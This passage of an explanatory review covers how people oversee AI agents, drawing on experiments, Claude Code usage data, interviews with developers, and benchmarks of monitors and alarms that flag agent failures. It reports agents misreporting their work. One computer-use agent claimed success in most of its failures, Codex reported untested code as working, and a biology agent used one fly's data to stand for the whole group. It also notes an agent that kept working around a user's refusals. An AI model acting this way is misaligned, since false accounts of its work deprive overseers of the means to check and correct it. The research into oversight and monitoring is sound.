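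Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making people work for information doesn't help if they need it to find the error. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), people saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong suggestions less than people who got no explanation, but more than people who got a full one.

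### Questions about an AI's plan

None of those experiments involved an agent's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closer in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, where they gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan left out a necessary step, one included a wrong step, and one added irrelevant steps.

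Participants rated how ready the work was, then later rated it again and wrote feedback. Between the two ratings, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, choosing from a list or writing their own. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

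Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who were asked "what if" accepted the most. That difference was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing, and the abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true only as a ranking of the groups.

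The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the unadjusted averages in two ways. The assumptions group had the highest average accuracy, but the model gives it less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. The model also estimates that people did better on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, while the averages show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the model had counted inaccurate feedback as success, which would mean the assumptions question clearly helped. The paper doesn't say the model did this, so the result can't count as evidence for either side.

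The questions added little work by participants' own account, as ratings of overall workload didn't differ reliably between the groups. People rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although that combination didn't produce the most accurate feedback. In separate interviews with 12 people, ten would have liked at least one of the questions in their everyday tools, but one participant called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful". These people had used the questions for an hour and might feel differently after a month.

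### Giving a reason before approving

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose putting such questions to people who oversee agents. (This is Avijit Ghosh; Ahana Ghosh led the writing experiment.) They suggest "reasoning probes" for high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This is less strict than the account on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, which presented the idea as requiring users to state the reasons or assumptions behind an approval. The probes are one of about two dozen measures, which also include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, giving them breaks, and rotating them between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that several measures should work together, but their position paper tests none of them.

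A programmer who has just run the pre-merge checks could honestly answer such a question with "that the checks are sufficient" and still approve the faulty code. She would have identified her mistake without acting on it. Asking "Which requirement have you not tested?" would give her something to do next. The traveller could justify paying £38 by saying it was the lowest fare. If she had recorded beforehand that she wanted to leave from Central after eight, the interface could have compared her note with the booking. The comparison couldn't have protected her from the refund terms, because she hadn't thought about them.

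Another proposed measure is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. A missed canary can trigger a break or retraining. Participants in the coding experiment improved in the second round, just after learning which of their solutions had failed, which is encouraging for this approach. Mitchell and colleagues warn that canaries and similar monitoring are also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

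Forcing people to think adds time to every approval but helps only when the action is wrong. If each approval takes *t* seconds longer, a share *p* of the actions is wrong, and the share of wrong actions people accept falls by *d*, then each extra error avoided takes *t* / (*p* × *d*) seconds. The table uses a 30-second delay and the 16-point drop in following bad advice that Buçinca and colleagues measured.

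| Share of actions that are wrong | Approvals per extra error avoided | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the meal experiment | 25 | 12.5 minutes |
| 2% | About 310 | 2.6 hours |
| 0.2% | About 3,100 | 26 hours |

The calculation favours forcing because it assumes that the benefit is as large when errors are rare, that it doesn't fade as people get used to the question, and that they reject no additional correct actions. Even with these assumptions, 2.6 hours is far too long to spend avoiding a bad £38 booking, though it could be well worth it if the error would delete a company's live database.

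People must also tolerate the interruptions. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from forcing on average. The measured dislike was fairly mild: on a five-point scale, participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately, and they found the task no more difficult. But people in experiments are paid to stay until the end. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon systems that demand such effort, and thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept them.

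## Observations of people overseeing agents at work

Researchers who plant errors can count how many people catch them, but their participants do assigned tasks and know they are in a study. Records of everyday use cover far more people doing work they care about. However, nobody has checked which of the actions those people approved were wrong.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It combines records of whole Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify customers' sessions rather than reading them themselves.

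At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before running commands or changing files unless the user altered its settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

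Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder reads the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The switch to automatic approval could raise the interruption rate by itself, because someone who can't reject an action at a prompt has to interrupt instead. But it probably can't explain the whole rise. The share of sessions without approvals goes from 20% to 40%, and the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9% of turns. For the switch alone to account for this, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they approve nothing, assuming all sessions have the same number of turns. That 21-fold difference seems too large. Experienced users may also be watching more closely or, as Anthropic acknowledges, giving the agent harder work.

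They may also have been different people from the start. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have left long before reaching that many.

People sometimes interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because users had enough help to continue by themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic considers both this decline and an increase in interruptions by its customers encouraging. Both interpretations could be right, but neither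 count includes the errors that people missed.

People were less involved in complex tasks. In the sample of single actions, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes recorded a person as involved when no one was.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither describes its sample or the time period it covers, so the difference isn't evidence that approvals became more common.

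The later post suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex. A high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were safe. If *p* is the share of requests that people should reject, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share they actually reject is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*. The table gives three invented cases in which people approve 97% of requests.

| | Bad requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 requests |
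|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, fairly safe agent | 2% | 95% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Inattentive user, fairly safe agent | 2% | 14% | 2.8% | 17 |
| Inattentive user, riskier agent | 10% | 14% | 1.8% | 86 |

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But asking for a different plan is a normal part of planning, whereas most individual commands are probably harmless. Only 0.8% of the actions in the February sample appeared irreversible.

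The 97% approval rate also excludes the most permissive users, who have switched prompts off and so have nothing to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate therefore understates the share of actions that nobody reviews.

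Experts could judge a random sample of requests, without knowing what the user had decided, to find out whether approvals reflect safe requests or inattention. This would give all three quantities in the formula. Recording how long people look at each request would help less, since someone who approves a familiar command in one second may be right to do so. Researchers could also plant a request that everyone should reject.

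Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points, so inattention was clearly widespread among them. But they weren't protecting their own code, and might be more careful if they were. The post doesn't report their false-alarm rate or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

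Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used the results to justify starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in auto mode from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, software checks actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands in the test. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the planted test because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and because both percentages depend on what the safety systems flag as well as on what the agent does.

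Some evidence comes from outside the company. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines usage data from Claude Code with records of programmers' output on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It classifies agents by how long they run and how involved people are, which again doesn't measure errors. An experiment by Yan, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, comes closer to measuring them. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

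### What people read before they approve

Usage records don't contain people's reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, mostly for 30 to 45 minutes, and then surveyed 115. They recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media. The table gives answers from the 107 people who continued to the permission questions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

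| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Looks mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Takes more care over writing, deleting or extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Takes more care over unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These answers probably overstate how careful the respondents were. Seventy per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. The survey also ended early for people who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which may have excluded some of the least attentive users from the table.

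Almost all respondents were relatively willing to give an agent read-only access, but 62% would never give it sensitive data and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Skimming requests may be sensible for someone who reliably stops at such limits, if the request makes it obvious when an action would cross one.

Permissions can also fail to match what the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests during debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

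*Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that tools let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out an approach. If the traveller rejects the 05:50 from Riverside, her agent could reasonably propose the 06:20 from the same station, but she may have meant not to leave from Riverside at all.

### Habituation, fatigue and deadlines

People can stop reading permission requests through habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Let the Agent Do It?* compares repeated requests with security warnings, which people also learn to ignore. A user may instead have learned, correctly, that the requests are nearly always safe. Others stop reading because they are tired. One interviewee found reading and approving each request exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

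Deadlines matter too. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything.

Interviews are good for finding causes like this, because a log of approvals wouldn't record a deadline. They are much worse at showing how much each cause matters. People may not notice their attention fading, and someone who blames a deadline can't know whether they would have caught the error with another hour. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but that answer combines the three causes.

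An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people a tight or loose deadline, and few or many earlier requests, before planting a dangerous one. Someone who has only learned that routine requests are safe should still stop at a plainly different command. Anthropic's testers became worse at stopping at such commands as the prompts accumulated, which suggests habituation or fatigue more than sensible learning.

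The right design depends on the cause. Making risky requests look different from the others might overcome habituation, while a tired user needs fewer requests. Neither change helps much when the user has to ship in three hours.

The approval history is also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that software that learns from past decisions could mistake 50 hurried clicks for 50 expressions of a preference, and so automate approvals that the user gave without paying attention.

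### What developers do besides approving

Permission requests are only part of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 developers, lasting about an hour each, from July and August 2025. All the developers used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fall into four stages:

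- **Control in advance.** Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One listed things that the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file that explained the project to the agent, while a third had barely touched the default settings.
- **Co-planning.** Developers drafted plans with the agent and divided work into small pieces that they could test separately. If the agent still missed the point, one of them wrote the crucial lines of code by hand.
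- **Monitoring.** Few watched the agent work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log.
- **Review afterwards.** They read the changed code, ran tests or had another model check the result. They talked about this stage more than any other.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers assigned small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. When a run took unusually long, some developers inferred that something was wrong. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

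In the 2026 survey, by contrast, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The two results may be compatible, since someone who did this only occasionally could still choose that answer. Agents had also changed in the intervening year. Still, it would be risky to assume that people who approve less are watching more.

Co-planning appealed to developers partly because it reduced later checking, but they struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed. One felt silly telling the agent to use Python, which seemed obvious. Another had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it could make a technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later.

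How closely developers reviewed an agent's work depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on an exact explanation of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When an agent fixed one fault, developers felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

### Shortcuts in reviewing code

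Developers couldn't inspect everything, so they relied on four shortcuts. The table's last column draws mostly on the experiments and product tests in earlier sections.

| Shortcut | Its appeal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | A plan is much shorter than the code | Magentic-UI's agents often did more than the approved step described |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Test results are quick to read | Six silent defects passed every required check |
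| Skim the changes and the agent's explanation | Obvious faults may stand out | A tidy process can contain a wrong price |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer has little basis for objecting | The developer is also least able to notice an error |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought it "looked legit", but a reviewer new to Go can miss mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would recognise. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both could have misread the request in the same way.

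Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, and eventually called them imperfect but necessary. The interviews support the "imperfect" part and explain why developers find the shortcuts reasonable, but they can't establish how many errors slipped through or whether a better check was practical. A quick look may be enough for a short-lived prototype.

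These were also experienced people at well-resourced companies, working on fairly small tasks. Someone without a test suite or a colleague to ask could have more trouble, particularly when the agent runs for a long time.

### One fly in place of many

Interviewees can describe only the shortcuts they know about, whether their own or an agent's. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary tasks in computational biology. The team ran systems such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and examined the results and traces afterward.

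In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies near a small light to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The correct method was to calculate each fly's average speed in each condition and then average across the flies. The agent delivered a tidy file, and the numbers in it fell within the range that the team had set for a correct answer.

When the team examined the run, they found that the agent had skipped the calculation for each fly. The agent had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The project's lead researcher, who is given the pseudonym Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

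An agent can get the right answer by a bad method. Suppose four flies move at 8, 12, 13 and 19 millimetres per second, an average of 13. An agent that uses the third fly's speed for all four reports the correct average, but if it uses the fourth fly's speed, it reports 19. Checking only the average would miss the problem in the first case, although the method is equally bad in both. Asking how much the flies' speeds differed would expose the shortcut, because the agent's four speeds would be identical.

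Ryo had a quick check for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The left and right front legs of a walking fly alternate, so their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase on a graph. If they don't, something has gone wrong. This check works well for gross errors, but it can miss a one-frame shift in the video. Such a shift can occur when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but every label is off by one frame.

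A more detailed request might have prevented the fly shortcut. The team debated how much of the method to specify, and its supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Scientists doing ordinary work don't have that worry, but to write such a prompt they would have to spell out norms that a trained colleague would follow without being told.

Fieldwork let Passi and Singh connect a finished result to the way the agent had produced it. They don't report how many runs the team examined, so we can't tell how often agents take such shortcuts. The team's job also included finding these shortcuts, whereas a biologist who only wanted the average speed might have had no reason to look further.

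### Who bears responsibility

Requiring more approvals looks pointless if people approve almost everything. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather emphasize whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, and it asks developers to provide trustworthy ways to see what the agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it.

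Testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, which supports the first half of this argument. The second half depends on people monitoring well, and there is much less evidence that they do. Anthropic's records show that experienced users interrupt more often, but the developers in the 2025 interviews seldom watched at all. Anthropic later had software check the actions, although it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

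Passi and Singh also think that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of an agent. But they object to treating the user as the safety mechanism. Companies provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easy to add, without giving users enough knowledge of the agent, a usable view of its work or real control over it. When something goes wrong, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

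They would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result to the steps behind it. Deployers should give overseers time and training, and decide in advance who can stop a run, withdraw an agent's access or demand an independent review. Deployers should also secure access to the relevant logs before an incident, so that they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill afterwards.

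In the interviews, the practitioner with three hours lacked time, and the developer working in Go lacked knowledge. A developer whose agent had been set up by another team had limited authority and didn't think they could choose its model. But these are individual accounts, and Passi worked on both the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. None of these studies tested whether more time or authority would help people catch more errors.

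Users who switch off every prompt before running an agent on a company's live database also bear some responsibility for the result, even if the prompts were tiresome. It is harder to blame someone who reads what the interface displays and approves an action when the display omits a crucial detail.

The traveller is in that position if the box shows only "Pay £38?" If it shows Riverside, 05:50 and that there is no refund, but she clicks without looking, more of the fault is hers. If booking travel is her job and her employer expects her to approve 200 purchases an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. A clearer box would help, but her employer would still have given her too little time to check.

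## Benchmark tests of software that picks actions for human review

An employee with 18 seconds to review each purchase can't read every purchase's trace. Her employer could have software read the traces first and pass on only the purchases that look doubtful. Researchers have begun to test such software on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. These tests measure how well the software picks, but they don't include the person who reviews what it picks.

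The traces in the Magentic-UI studies were wordy, and those of long coding sessions are much wordier. Sessions in one benchmark average about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In ordinary English, that would be roughly 40,000 words, which would take nearly three hours to read at 240 words a minute.

### How a filter becomes part of the interface

An overseer first sees the actions that a filter selects, and often sees no others. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who relied on automatic alerts about health data and missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators that the screen didn't display first. When there were few alerts, they couldn't tell whether little had happened or the alerts were badly calibrated. Similarly, an overseer with an empty review queue can't tell whether no actions needed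 review or the filter missed them.

The designer must choose which cases a person reviews and what evidence they see. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, sends a run to a human reviewer if, for example, its automatic judges disagree or lack confidence. The reviewer receives the disputed part of the run, the relevant rule, and the state of the environment before and after. An error that every judge confidently misses would meet neither condition.

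AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience*, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's trace against them. This suits an agent with written policies, such as one that handles airline refunds. The tool has no rule to check when the instructions leave something out, as when a traveller never mentions Central.

If the agent keeps working while a case waits for review, a rejection may arrive after later actions have taken effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends stating which actions the agent may not take during the wait. It also recommends that people review a sample of the unflagged cases to learn what the filter is missing.

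### The three tests in AgentMonBench

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors, which are language models that read an agent's work and pick out decisions the user should verify. The benchmark has three tests of 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

**SpecGAP** tests whether a monitor can find behaviour in code that the task description doesn't cover. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from detailed descriptions of programs, four or five from most of them. In the paper's example, the missing requirement is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that can reverse the models' ranking.

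**SilentSwap** leaves the description intact and changes five behaviours in the code. One change replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning, so the score no longer measures what the description says it does. After each change, the program's existing tests must still pass, and a purpose-built test must pass on the original code but fail on the altered version. These changes closely resemble the silent defects that programmers fixed only 39% of the time.

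**FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and identifies the decision the user should have been able to confirm. In one example, the agent's cleanup step risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

Users' objections are a good source of answers because the users cared about the work, but they cover only the errors users noticed. A booking from Riverside would enter the test if the traveller complained during the session, but not if she discovered the mistake on Friday morning. FeedbackTrace therefore leaves out many of the errors that an overseer most needs help catching.

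The monitor's instructions in the main tests also reveal facts that an overseer wouldn't know. Each SilentSwap program contains exactly five changes, and each FeedbackTrace session contains a decision worth raising.

### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to prepare the material before a monitor reads it, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Fixed rules build the graph, without a language model:

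1. **Extract the evidence.** The program divides the material into small units and gives each one an identifier and a location. In code, a unit is often a single statement. In a session, it is a paragraph of the agent's reply, or a tool call together with its result.
2. **Group it into behaviours.** A behaviour in code combines a condition, an operation and a result. A behaviour in a session combines the user's demand, the agent's actions and the agent's response.
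3. **Link the behaviours.** The program collects behaviours into scopes, such as one function or one task, and connects the scopes. A link may record that one function calls another, or that a task refers back to an earlier one.
4. **Present a view.** For code, the program ranks files by how well they match the task description, and the monitor chooses which to open. It then sees the relevant functions, their immediate neighbours and the matching passages of the description. For a session, it sees the behaviours arranged by task. Each item keeps its identifier, so a reader can go back to the source.

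The monitor then identifies which decisions matter. In the invented ticket booking, one behaviour would contain the request for the cheapest two tickets, the search of both stations, the payment, and the report of two tickets for £38. Grouping these makes it easier to see that Riverside appears in the actions but not in the request or the report. The monitor still has to identify the station as something that matters to the traveller.

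### Where the graph helped and where it didn't

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks with and without the graph. The measures below all run from 0 to 1:

- *Semantic F1* scores the missing requirements that the monitor finds. If *P* is the share of its findings that match a missing requirement and *R* is the share of missing requirements it finds, the score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Partial matches count half. A monitor that lists ten findings, four of which match, when five requirements are missing scores 0.53.
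- *Localization score* measures how far the lines of code that the monitor cites overlap with the changed lines.
- *Change correctness* is 1 if the monitor explains all five changes correctly, 0.5 if it explains four, and 0 otherwise.
- *Verification point alignment* is 1 if the monitor describes the decision that the user should confirm, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 otherwise.
- *Evidence hit rate* is the share of sessions in which the monitor cites at least one of the reference pieces of evidence. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the share of errors caught.

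The table gives each score without the graph, then with it.

| Test and measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP, semantic F1 | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.481 → 0.526 |
| SilentSwap, localization score | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.560 → 0.708 |
| SilentSwap, change correctness | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.678 → 0.710 |
| FeedbackTrace, verification point alignment | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.443 → 0.518 |
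| FeedbackTrace, evidence hit rate | 0.530 → 0.570 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.510 → 0.570 |

On SilentSwap, the graph helped monitors find changes more than it helped them explain what had changed. Luna's explanations barely improved. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got slightly worse at finding missing requirements, and GPT-5.6 Terra got slightly worse at describing the decision to confirm.

The paper gives no margins of error, and some gains are only a few sessions out of 100. All eight models improved on evidence hit rate, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though they all read the same sessions. Two language models assigned the scores that depend on meaning, and in 8 of 48 comparisons they disagreed about whether the graph had helped.

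The graph helped more on long sessions. Without it, the three models in the table had an average evidence hit rate of 0.667 on the shortest third of sessions and 0.422 on the longest third. The graph added 0.108 on the longest third, about twice its average gain.

In a separate test without the hint, three monitors read and labelled 100 sessions, 50 with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. The table gives their hit and false-alarm rates, and the sensitivity *d′* calculated from them.

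| Monitor | Without the graph | *d′* | With the graph | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% hits, 88% false alarms | 0.1 | 94% hits, 84% false alarms | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% hits, 40% false alarms | 0.3 | 58% hits, 30% false alarms | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% hits, 36% false alarms | 0.3 | 54% hits, 16% false alarms | 1.1 |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its high hit rate means little. GLM-5.3 with the graph did best, but it missed 46% of the sessions it should have flagged. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 14 percentage points. A correct label counted as a hit even if the reason was wrong. On SilentSwap programs, the graph raised Luna's false-alarm rate from 52% to 58%.

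Most of the failures that Sun and colleagues examined were errors of judgement. On every test, the three models in the tables had the relevant evidence in view in at least 69% of their failures. They had it in every FeedbackTrace failure, which is less surprising because the monitor received the whole session. People reading Magentic-UI's traces had a similar difficulty judging the evidence in front of them.

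Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, all four checks of an outside service passed because the program had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported success when it worked alone, but with the review procedure it disclosed that the live connection was untested. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because Codex did each task only once with the procedure and once without, and it was reviewing its own work.

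### An alarm for computer-use agents

Software can also watch for signs that a run is going badly. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied a computer-use agent that solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks. The agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. Its claims of success were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when made after more than fifty.

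The agent could declare failure but never did. Its instructions probably contributed, since they allowed this only for unrecoverable errors and discouraged the agent from questioning an earlier check that the task was possible. On four impossible tasks, it concluded that the task couldn't be done but then deferred to the check. A weaker agent on the same set of tasks declared failure 142 times, but more than half of its success claims were false. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that evidence outside a model's own account should establish whether it succeeded, and these results support that view.

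CURA, the alarm that Kumar and colleagues built, scores each step for signs of trouble. These include phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, unusually long output, and screens that keep recurring. It adds the scores up as the run continues:

*W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t*) − 0.5)

*S*(*t*) is the score of step *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the running total, which starts at zero. A step that scores 3.5 adds 3 to the total, and an ordinary step that scores 0 subtracts 0.5. At one of the tested settings, the alarm sounds when the total reaches about 17, so six steps of 3.5 in a row would set it off. Kumar and colleagues used successful runs to set the threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen limit. They don't guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

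At that setting, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42%), typically 31 steps before the run ended. It also sounded in 19 of the 290 successful runs (6.6%). A simpler alarm based only on the amount of text the agent produced caught 34% of the failures, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

CURA works best when an agent visibly struggles. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the document editor and media player. It would probably miss an agent that books the wrong train quickly and smoothly.

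Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive setting. When the alarm sounded, another language model, Claude Opus 5, acted as the overseer in place of a person. It read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, and either sent a correction or made the agent plan again. The alarm sounded in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks now succeeded.

It isn't clear how many of these recoveries the alarm caused. Having Claude Opus 5 write the plan from the start also recovered 23 tasks, and Kumar and colleagues think 13 recoveries under either method could be due to ordinary variation between runs. They didn't test interventions at random moments. The more sensitive setting also raised false alarms on 46 tasks that the agent had originally solved, and eight of them failed when rerun with the overseer available, which reduced the net gain to 15 tasks.

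### Why most alarms can be false

About 20% of the tasks in the CURA study failed. With a more reliable agent, a much larger share of the alarms would be false, because there would be more successful runs in which the alarm could sound. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs with CURA's published rates, and with a hypothetical better alarm that catches 90% of failures and sounds in 5% of successes.

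| Runs that fail | CURA: real and false alarms | Share real | Better alarm: real and false alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 846 and 528 | 62% | 1,800 and 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 212 and 627 | 25% | 450 and 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 42 and 653 | 6% | 90 and 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 4 and 659 | 0.6% | 9 and 500 | 2% |

If 1% of runs fail, the better alarm's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.9% for half of its warnings to be real. Alarms can still save work even when most of them are false. In the third row, a reviewer who checks only the runs CURA flags misses 58 failures, but she finds a failure in about one of every 16 runs she checks, compared with one in 100 if she picks runs at random.

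The table holds an alarm's rates constant, but they may change as the agent improves. When Kumar and colleagues applied the original threshold to runs planned by a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

When software checks every action, false alarms accumulate over an episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for tool calls in which an agent leaks information. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of calls, but 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. If every flag stopped the agent, people would be interrupted in most episodes.

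Other fields have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily security alerts were linked to real attacks. In medicine, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes by tired clinicians, so the override rates are ambiguous in the same way as Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

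### The person after the filter

A benchmark can show that a monitor selected the right decision, but not that anyone read the selection, believed it, or acted in time. Suppose CURA flags 42% of failures and a reviewer recognises 54% of the flagged ones as wrong, which is the share of wrong answers that people caught with Magentic-UI's traces. Together they would catch 23% of all failures, if the reviewer looked at nothing else and found flagged failures no easier or harder to recognise than those wrong answers.

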